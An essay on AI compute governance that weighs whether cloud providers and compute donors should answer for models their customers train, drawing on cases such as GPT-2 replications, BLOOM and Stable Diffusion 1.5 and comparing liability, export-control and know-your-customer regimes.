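EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme, uses peer review to allocate large amounts of computing time. Its 2021 regulation restricted the machines to civilian uses. EuroHPC expects researchers who get free time for open research to publish their results, but it also offers access to start-ups and small companies developing products, for which full publication would make less sense.

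The UK's AI Research Resource includes the Isambard-AI machine in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, runs calls for proposals and generally leaves ethical approval to the applicant's institution. Its open-access policy covers research articles but not model weights.

That distinction applies to the other programmes too. A grantee can often meet an expectation of openness by publishing a paper and some code while keeping the weights private. Ethics review also tends to happen at the proposal stage, before there is a model to test.

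### Two student copies of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared misuse. That June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained a model of the same size on TPUs from Google's programme, then called the TensorFlow Research Cloud. He planned to publish it on 1 July.

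He changed his mind after discussions with people at OpenAI and elsewhere. In a post called *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, he explained that he still didn't think GPT-2 was especially dangerous, but he expected that someone would eventually build a model that was, and he thought researchers needed a habit of caution before then. His copy also turned out to be weaker than the original.

In August two students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy of GPT-2 that they had also trained on compute from Google. The compute would have cost about $50,000. They argued in *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too* that others could easily do the same, and that researchers needed such models to learn to detect machine-written text. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

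The Brown students' prediction about harm looks better in hindsight, though Leahy's argument was about later models. Google doesn't appear to have had a say in either decision, but it was supporting both projects and could have put the students in touch with Leahy. Leahy's decision to withhold his model achieved little once the students, who had the same donor, published an equivalent one.

### BLOOM on Jean Zay

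BLOOM had a public donor and a much more formal process. BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face, trained this language model on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. The French research agencies CNRS and GENCI gave computing time worth about €3 million. Training used 384 chips for nearly four months in 2022, or about 1.1 million chip-hours.

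Everyone involved knew from the start that BLOOM's weights would be public. BigScience wrote an ethical charter and set up working groups on data and licensing, then released the model under a licence that forbids certain uses, including harassment and giving medical advice. These safeguards came mainly from the researchers, not from conditions the computing centre imposed.

The licence gives BigScience grounds to object to misuse, but it can't stop someone who has downloaded the weights and ignores the terms. BLOOM is therefore better evidence that an open project can plan its release carefully than that careful planning prevents harm. A small group with a short grant couldn't copy most of this process.

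### Runway and Stability AI

Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take down Runway's release of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, then withdrew the request. The dispute was about who gets to decide on a release. Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work on the image generator, and Stability donated the compute, which it rented from Amazon. The original training took 150,000 chip-hours, according to the model's documentation.

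Runway published version 1.5 on 20 October 2022. Hugging Face posted a notice that Stability considered the release a leak of its intellectual property. Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, denied any breach and called the model a continuation of research that the group had already published.

On the same day, Daniel Jeffries, Stability's chief information officer, publicly explained why the company had been holding the model back. He said regulators and the public wanted more attention to illegal and harmful uses. He may have been sincere, but Stability had just raised $101 million and competed with Runway, so it also had a commercial reason to control the release.

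Before it supplied any chips, Stability could have asked for a written right to delay publication. By October 2022 it had little leverage left, because Runway had the weights and earlier versions were already public under a licence that let people build on them.

A short delay might not have revealed the most serious problem. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the source of the model's training images, included links to child sexual abuse material. Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face in 2024, but other people had copies. A review before release could have caught this by comparing the training images with databases of known abuse material, but probably not by only testing some prompts.

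### Does a donor owe more than a seller?

A donor that has read a proposal usually knows more about the project than a seller would, and it chose that project over others. A group that depends on a grant may be unable to train its model without one, so the donor's decision is more likely than a seller's to be a cause of what follows.

Some donors also want grantees to release their work, whereas sellers of compute rarely care whether their customers publish anything. A donor that makes openness a condition of support can't easily claim that publication was solely the grantee's responsibility.

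If the risk of liability made donors stop giving, it would mostly hurt universities and non-profits that can't afford commercial prices. Basing a donor's duty on what it read in proposals would also encourage it to read less. It could replace proposals with a lottery, and would then know as little about the projects it supports as a self-service cloud does about its customers' projects.

The threat to academic freedom is a more serious objection to letting donors vet results. Google might be tempted to delay a study that found security flaws in its products, and a government might do the same with research that embarrassed a ministry. Neither would have to refuse openly, since a slow review can make a paper useless. Even an honest reviewer could be too cautious, because critics will notice a harmful model that the donor approved but not a useful one that it blocked.

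These objections are strong against making donors pay for harm, but much weaker against asking them to take reasonable care when they choose projects and set conditions. A donor that reads a plan to publish a model for making intimate images should refuse to support it, whether or not the law would hold the donor liable. A seller that had negotiated a reserved cluster and read the same plan should also refuse, so a supplier's responsibility depends mostly on what it knows, not on whether it charges. Blaming the donor in the research grant case for strangers' misuse would be unfair if the proposal contained no particular warning of it.

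Research funders in biology offer a partial precedent. American funding agencies have required institutions to review certain experiments with dangerous pathogens, without being treated as if they had produced the results. But reviewers in biology can start from a list of pathogens, and no comparable list exists for models.

### Conditions a donor could attach

A donor could begin by asking applicants whether they plan to publish weights, under what licence and on which site. This takes little effort and would also let the donor introduce groups that are working on similar models, so that one group doesn't delay its release only for another to publish a similar model without knowing about the delay.

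Only the few projects that need it should be reviewed before release. These might include image models trained on pictures of real people, or models that the group expects to help with dangerous biology. A review by two specialists over two weeks might cost $20,000. That is about 1% of a grant the size of BLOOM's, at $2 per chip-hour, but 13 times a grant the size of the short rental. For small image projects, automatic checks of the training data would be more realistic.

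An outside panel should decide whether the group can release the model's weights, because the donor may have its own interests. The agreement could let the group release them if the panel hasn't responded within 30 days. The panel would have to give written reasons for any delay, and the group could appeal. The review should cover only the weights, so that the group is free to publish its paper, including any criticism of the donor. Some risk to academic freedom would remain, since other researchers sometimes need the weights to check a result, but the panel could allow them controlled access.

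A donor's lawyers might object to reviewing models. In many US states, someone who takes on a safety check can be liable for physical harm that results from doing it carelessly, so a donor that reviews a model may risk liability that it could have avoided by doing nothing. Legislators could fix this by protecting donors that review models in good faith.

The donor also has to keep some leverage. It could supply the computing time in four parts and check before each that the project still matches the proposal. It should hold back enough computing time for the final safety tests, because after training the donor can do little except refuse future grants or sue for breach of contract.

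## Which rules fit which kind of compute access?

A donor can set conditions for each grant separately, but a legislature needs rules that also work for a self-service cloud and for a cluster that costs its customer $144 million. The four bodies of law offer it very different models. The table's KYC column follows the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected final rules by the end of that year, but the department apparently never issued them.

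| | Contributory copyright liability (US) | Safe harbours | Arms brokering and export controls (US) | KYC duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A customer infringes, and the provider induced this or tailored its service to it | A claim about material that the provider stores or carries | Arranging an arms deal, or supplying chips for a data centre that gives certain companies over 12 million TPP | A foreign customer opens an account or trains a large model with certain capabilities |
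| Knowledge required | Intent that customers infringe | Knowledge of specific illegal material usually ends the protection, though not under Section 230 | None for civil brokering penalties; for chips, at least awareness of a high probability | None for identity checks; knowledge of the training run for reports |
| Before or after harm | After | Usually after | Before | Before |
| Who decides | A court | The provider, then a court | A licensing office | The provider, supervised by a regulator |
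| Sanction | Damages of up to $150,000 per work | Loss of protection, so that ordinary liability applies | Fines, prison or loss of future chips | Fines, or prison for wilful violations |
| Does it reach a public release of weights? | Only if the provider encouraged an infringing release | Yes, for a site that hosts the weights | Not for most models | No |

None of these rules makes a company answer for a developer's decision to publish weights merely because it supplied the training compute.

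### Rating the four regimes

The five criteria are what the provider knows, whether it can prevent harm, what checking costs, whether victims can reach the developer, and how a rule affects lawful users. The ratings below are judgements about compute providers and might differ for another industry.

| Criterion | Contributory copyright liability | Safe harbours | Arms brokering and export controls | KYC duties |
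|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes account of what the provider knows | Poor: a provider that knows of planned piracy can still supply the chips | Fair: a specific notice counts, but only for stored files | Good: deliberate ignorance is no excuse | Fair: the provider learns who the customer is, but seldom what the model will do |
| Uses the provider's ability to prevent harm | Poor: there is no duty to stop a customer | Fair: a host can delete a file, but a training cloud often has nothing left to delete | Good: the check comes before supply, and many foreign suppliers must comply too | Fair: a large customer has few alternatives, but a small one can go elsewhere |
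| Keeps checks proportionate to the sale | Good: it requires no checks | Good: complainants do most of the searching | Fair: a licence is affordable for a cluster but not for eight chips | Fair: a basic check is cheap, but a full review can cost more than a small rental |
| Helps if the developer is missing or bankrupt | Poor: the provider rarely owes anything | Poor: victims may get a file removed but no money | Poor: fines go to the government | Fair: records may identify the customer |
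| Spares lawful users | Good: providers have little reason to refuse them | Fair: hosts may remove lawful files to be safe | Poor: a company's headquarters can matter more than its purpose | Fair: most honest customers pass, but they lose some privacy |

Adding up the ratings would be a mistake, because the criteria matter to different degrees in each case. Contributory liability gets its two good ratings because it requires almost nothing of providers. Export controls get a poor rating for lawful users because a Chinese company training a translation model may need the same licence as one training a model for cyberattacks. BIS could reply that it reviews applications case by case and has exempted recommender systems.

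Under these rules, only copyright owners would get compensation from the provider for harm caused by a customer's model. A legislature that wanted providers to compensate anyone else would have to rely on negligence law or create a new right to sue.

The criteria also barely address how severe the harm could be. *From Compute to Coercion*, a paper on AI-enabled operations by one state against another, would set providers' duties partly by the severity and likelihood of harm. Its other factors, which are knowledge, control over the infrastructure, the means available, and leverage over the customer, are close to the criteria above. The potential severity of harm is a good reason to impose stricter checks on a few very large customers, even if most of them are respectable.

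### The dedicated cluster

The provider in the dedicated cluster case knows who the developer is, how many chips it uses and roughly when training will finish. As a part-owner, it may also hear about test results. It can't know at the start what the model will be able to do. It has about 100 days to stop the run, if its contract allows that. A contract like CoreWeave's with OpenAI would allow it only if an authority demanded it or the developer stopped paying.

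Which law applies today depends on facts mostly unrelated to safety. The provider needs an export licence if the cluster is abroad and the developer's parent company is Chinese, and it may be vicariously liable if the training infringed copyright. But none of the four regimes gives the provider a reason to object if a French developer trains on licensed data and skips its safety tests.

A know-your-customer duty would do the most good for its cost. Even a $4,500 review is only about 0.003% of the rental price. But a standard identity check would mostly confirm what the provider already knows, so the duty should also require the provider to ask for proof that the developer has notified the government of the run, as Heim and colleagues suggest. The law would also have to override any contract that prevented the provider from suspending a developer who lacks that proof.

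This wouldn't improve the developer's tests. Someone at a government agency would still have to read the notification and know what to ask about it.

### The short rental

In the short rental, the provider has a card number, an email address and some connection records. It could stop the job at any time during the four days, but it has no reason to. None of the four regimes currently holds the provider responsible for the images. The customer may have committed a crime, and a site that hosts the images or the model may have to remove them.

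More monitoring is unlikely to help. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers automated checks on the content of some cloud users' work, but doubts that they would be legally and commercially viable at the necessary scale. It also considers looking for unusual patterns of computing, but this works only if misuse takes an exceptional amount of computing, and eight chips for four days is an ordinary amount.

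Requiring the sites that host the model or the images to take them down offers victims the quickest help and costs the compute provider nothing. The case for checking every customer's identity is less clear. If a check costs $39 and one new account in 10,000 belongs to somebody like this customer, the checks would cost $390,000 for each such person. Some of these people would still get through with a stolen identity, and $390,000 is a lot to pay if the rest can do the same work at home.

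A cheaper rule would require providers to keep payment and connection records for two years, and to ask for identity documents only if something looked wrong, such as a card in another person's name. If the police later investigated the images, they could start with those records. Requiring a licence for every rental would be the worst choice, since the licensing office would know no more about this customer than the provider does.

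### The research grant

The donor in the research grant case read the proposal, so it may have known that the group would publish the weights. It couldn't have known which strangers would misuse them. It could have refused the grant or required a review before release, but it could do nothing once the weights were public.

Almost none of these rules apply to the donor today. It neither induced copyright infringement nor profited from it, section 744.24 doesn't cover a grantee in a country such as Canada, and any duties under the EU's AI Act would normally fall on the grantee.

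The most useful rule relative to its burden would require compute donors to ask applicants about their release plans, keep the answers, and review the few worrying projects before release. A careful donor might do this anyway. Elaborate identity checks would add little, because donors usually know who their grantees are. A licensing office would face the problem of approving a release to the whole public. Making donors liable for strangers' misuse would be worse still, because they could avoid the risk only by giving less.

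### Checks above a threshold, without liability

Each regime has weaknesses, so a legislature might combine parts of them. For example, it could require providers to check large customers but exempt providers from liability for those customers' models. Egan and Heim proposed the checks, and Heim and colleagues also want providers to have legal obligations as intermediaries. The exemption is an addition that neither proposal depends on.

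In the earlier example of a free model from which the provider earns $10,000, a compulsory $2,000 review leaves the provider with $8,000, so it still takes the project. The government only has to make skipping the review unprofitable. If inspectors catch one violation in 20, any fine above $40,000 is enough. The provider doesn't have to predict how a jury would react to a billion-dollar disaster. But the remaining $50,000 of expected harm still falls on the victims.

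The scheme also depends on a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says useful thresholds for AI must compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, existing rules provide no independent technical way to verify the computation that developers report. They also provide no way to detect developers that avoid a threshold by spreading training across several sites or by distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. A cloud provider's billing records are an independent check on at least part of the total computation, which is one of the better reasons to involve providers.

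### A safe harbour earned by checking

Another combination would protect a provider from liability if it carried out the required checks. There are precedents for rewarding compliance. Section 512 protects hosts that meet its conditions, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let data centres earn an approved status for receiving advanced chips. Some writers have proposed a similar exchange for AI developers, but extending it to compute providers is hypothetical.

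After *Cox*, American providers would have little reason to earn the safe harbour, because they mostly don't have the liability it would protect them from. Congress could create new liability to make the safe harbour attractive, but the burden would fall on small clouds and donors that couldn't afford the checks.

A narrower version could be useful for providers that invest in developers. It could bar courts from treating required checks as evidence of control in a vicarious copyright claim, much as the Digital Services Act protects voluntary investigations. These providers would then have less reason to avoid asking where the books came from.

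Any such protection should exclude a provider that knew what its customer was doing. Otherwise a cloud provider could complete the forms, read a customer's plan to make intimate images, keep supplying compute, and still be protected.

### Liability for ignoring a warning or joining in

A third combination would make a provider liable only if it ignored a specific warning or took part in the project. It draws on negligent entrustment and the law on aiding and abetting, and no one in particular advocates it. A warning should identify the account, describe the wrongdoing and include something that an employee can check. A support ticket describing the customer's plan would qualify, but a letter saying that some of the provider's customers are criminals would not.

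The provider would have to respond reasonably, which might mean calling the customer or limiting the number of chips before suspending anyone. The provider in the short rental would have no duty without the support ticket. Taking part would include choosing the training data or controlling the release, but not repairing the machines. The provider in the dedicated cluster could be liable if its engineers helped train the model and helped the developer ignore alarming test results.

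*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes assigning liability layer by layer, with a register of who controls each layer. A compute provider would then be liable for poor security that let thieves copy a developer's weights from its machines, but not for the developer's choice of data. This would be a sensible addition to the fault rule, because the provider is responsible for protecting its machines.

Competitors and harassers might send false warnings to get a customer cut off. The law could require complainants to sign a statement. It could go further than section 512 and make them pay for damage caused by reckless claims. It should also protect a provider that investigates properly and decides to keep the customer, even if that decision turns out to be wrong.

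This rule works well alongside mandatory checks. The checks cover large customers that nobody has complained about, and the threat of liability gives providers a reason to read the complaints they receive. After *Cox*, Congress would have to change the law to apply this rule to copyright.

### Licences for a few customers

The strictest combination would require a narrow class of customers to hold a licence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers under government oversight be authorised to train potentially risky frontier systems, and suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on taking part. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would link customer checks to licensing by requiring cloud providers to refuse computing above a threshold to anyone without approval. Regulators would inspect the providers'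 customer records, usage logs and system configurations.

GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* favours controls on the most intensive users of cloud computing, partly because a provider can shut off rented computing at any stage. A licensing office could therefore approve the start of a training run and reconsider if something changed.

The main problem is deciding which training runs need a licence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* starts with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and expects it to rise, so that it affects only a few frontier systems. Anthropic's 2026 models suggest that the threshold may have to fall instead. The licensing office would also need grounds for refusing an application before there was a model to test. It could assess the developer's security and testing plans, so that the compute provider would only have to check that the licence was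 genuine.

Whether to require permission before a training run depends on how bad the worst outcome could be. A wait of several weeks is justified if a single careless run could do irreparable damage. If the likely harms are pirated books and fraudulent emails, courts could probably deal with them afterwards.

### Would customers leave?

The most obvious objection to all four combinations is that customers would move abroad, though this would be difficult at present for a very large customer. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI chips* that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new computing power was even higher in the first half of 2026, at 78%. China had about 18% of the chips, but many of them are less powerful.

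A small customer has more choice of country. Lehdonvirta and colleagues surveyed six large cloud companies in October 2023 and found sites with suitable chips in 30 countries. Only the United States and the Netherlands had sites offering the H100, the most powerful chip in the survey. The survey is old and counts sites instead of chips, so it is weak evidence of where 30,000 chips are available. But it suggests that someone who needs eight chips can avoid any one country's rules.

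Developers can also build new data centres in other countries. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* modelled what makes a location profitable and found that the time it takes to get power matters more than energy costs or tax incentives. A $4,500 review is therefore unlikely to drive a data centre abroad, but a licence that delayed its opening by six months might. The Carnegie Endowment also calls the American lead fragile because of limits on electricity, permits and political support, and notes that Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract developers.

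A customer might stay in the country but avoid rules on rented computing by buying its own machines. Heim and colleagues would close this gap for large developers by treating a company's internal supply of computing like an outside provider's. Some of the largest developers own their clusters, so a rule that covered only rentals would give them an unfair advantage over developers that rent.

The rule couldn't cover a small customer's own graphics card. A card a sixth as fast as an H100 would take nearly six months to perform the short rental's 10^21 FLOP, but many fine-tunes of image models need far less compute. At the other extreme, smugglers may have taken more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate cited in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). That would be enough for 15 dedicated clusters, and cloud providers' customer checks would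 not have found them. Tavenner describes growing interest in verifying chips' locations, which would address smuggling more directly.

### Agreement between countries

Heim and colleagues think that several countries need to adopt their scheme, or developers will go wherever oversight is weakest. They also warn that the scheme could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, including to public bodies. A German ministry, for example, might not want an American cloud to report its training runs to Washington. Other governments would be easier to persuade if each country's providers reported to their own authorities, which then shared only specified information.

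International law may offer a starting point. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Lawyers call the resulting duty to take reasonable precautions "due diligence". *From Compute to Coercion* proposes that states meet this duty, where they have one, by requiring compute providers to identify customers, preserve records, report defined high-risk activity and restrict access in particular cases. It doesn't claim that companies owe the duty themselves.

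Due diligence is a duty to make an effort, so a state that imposed sensible checks could comply even if a customer evaded them. This standard is realistic and resembles how governments treat banks. But states disagree about how far the duty extends to harm done through computer networks, and a victim state would struggle to prove that another government knew about a particular training run.

Because so much computing power is in the United States, an agreement with a few allies could cover most large training runs outside China. It would be much less effective for short rentals, because a single uncooperative country with a few thousand chips can defeat it.

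### Would the largest clouds benefit?

Compliance has fixed costs, which a large cloud can spread over more customers. A compliance office that costs $1 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a provider that earns $1 billion, but 10% for one that earns $10 million. The market is already concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their share grew without any general know-your-customer (KYC) duty in the United States.

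Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition, since their scheme covers only customers whose computing costs tens of millions of dollars or more. That is probably right for Egan and Heim's original threshold, but a lower one would affect more providers. It would be better to exempt small orders from any provider than to exempt small providers, because customers with something to hide would choose an exempt provider. It would also be better to let small providers share a checking service.

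Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the largest clouds and also develop AI models, so a duty to explain a training run to the cloud provider could force a developer to reveal its plans to a competitor. The proof-of-notification scheme mostly avoids this, because the developer would give the details to the government and the cloud provider would see only a receipt.

### Refusing unpopular customers

Providers required to check customers might refuse those who are merely controversial. The First Amendment restrains the American government but doesn't stop a private cloud provider from dropping a customer whose model produces political satire or answers questions about abortion. A government that couldn't lawfully ban such a model might also hint to a few large cloud providers that serving its developer was risky.

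Vague rules make this more likely. The 2024 proposal's reporting trigger covered almost any large model, including, as the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes, models with safeguards against misuse. A provider that wanted an excuse to refuse a customer could usually have cited that trigger.

Besides giving refused customers a reason and an appeal, a law could limit safety refusals to a short list of grounds, such as an unverified owner, a missing notification or a specific warning that the provider had investigated. It might also require the provider to keep serving a large developer with few alternatives during the appeal, unless there was evidence of immediate danger. Providers could still refuse customers for commercial reasons, and some would no doubt describe a political decision as a commercial one.

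### Would providers take the checks seriously?

If providers aren't liable for their customers' models, they may treat the checks as a formality. A company is unlikely to welcome an employee's report of a problem with a $144 million order, and it suffers little if the model later harms strangers. This is a strong objection to relying on checks alone, and the main reason to keep providers liable when they ignore warnings.

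Inspections can supply some of the missing incentive. Banks' experience suggests that a duty without enforcement achieves very little. A regulator could compare a sample of bills with customer records, or have officials pose as customers to see whether a provider notices an obvious shell company. Inspectors can also look at what happened after a check raised concerns, which is more informative than checking whether every form was complete.

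A levy on computing could fund compensation for people harmed by a model even when its provider had met every requirement. Better incentives wouldn't help those people. At 0.1% of the price of computing, the levy would raise about $1.50 from the short rental and $144,000 from the dedicated cluster. Victims wouldn't have to prove that a provider was at fault, but careful and careless providers would pay the same rate. A fund of this size could also cover only a small part of a billion-dollar disaster.
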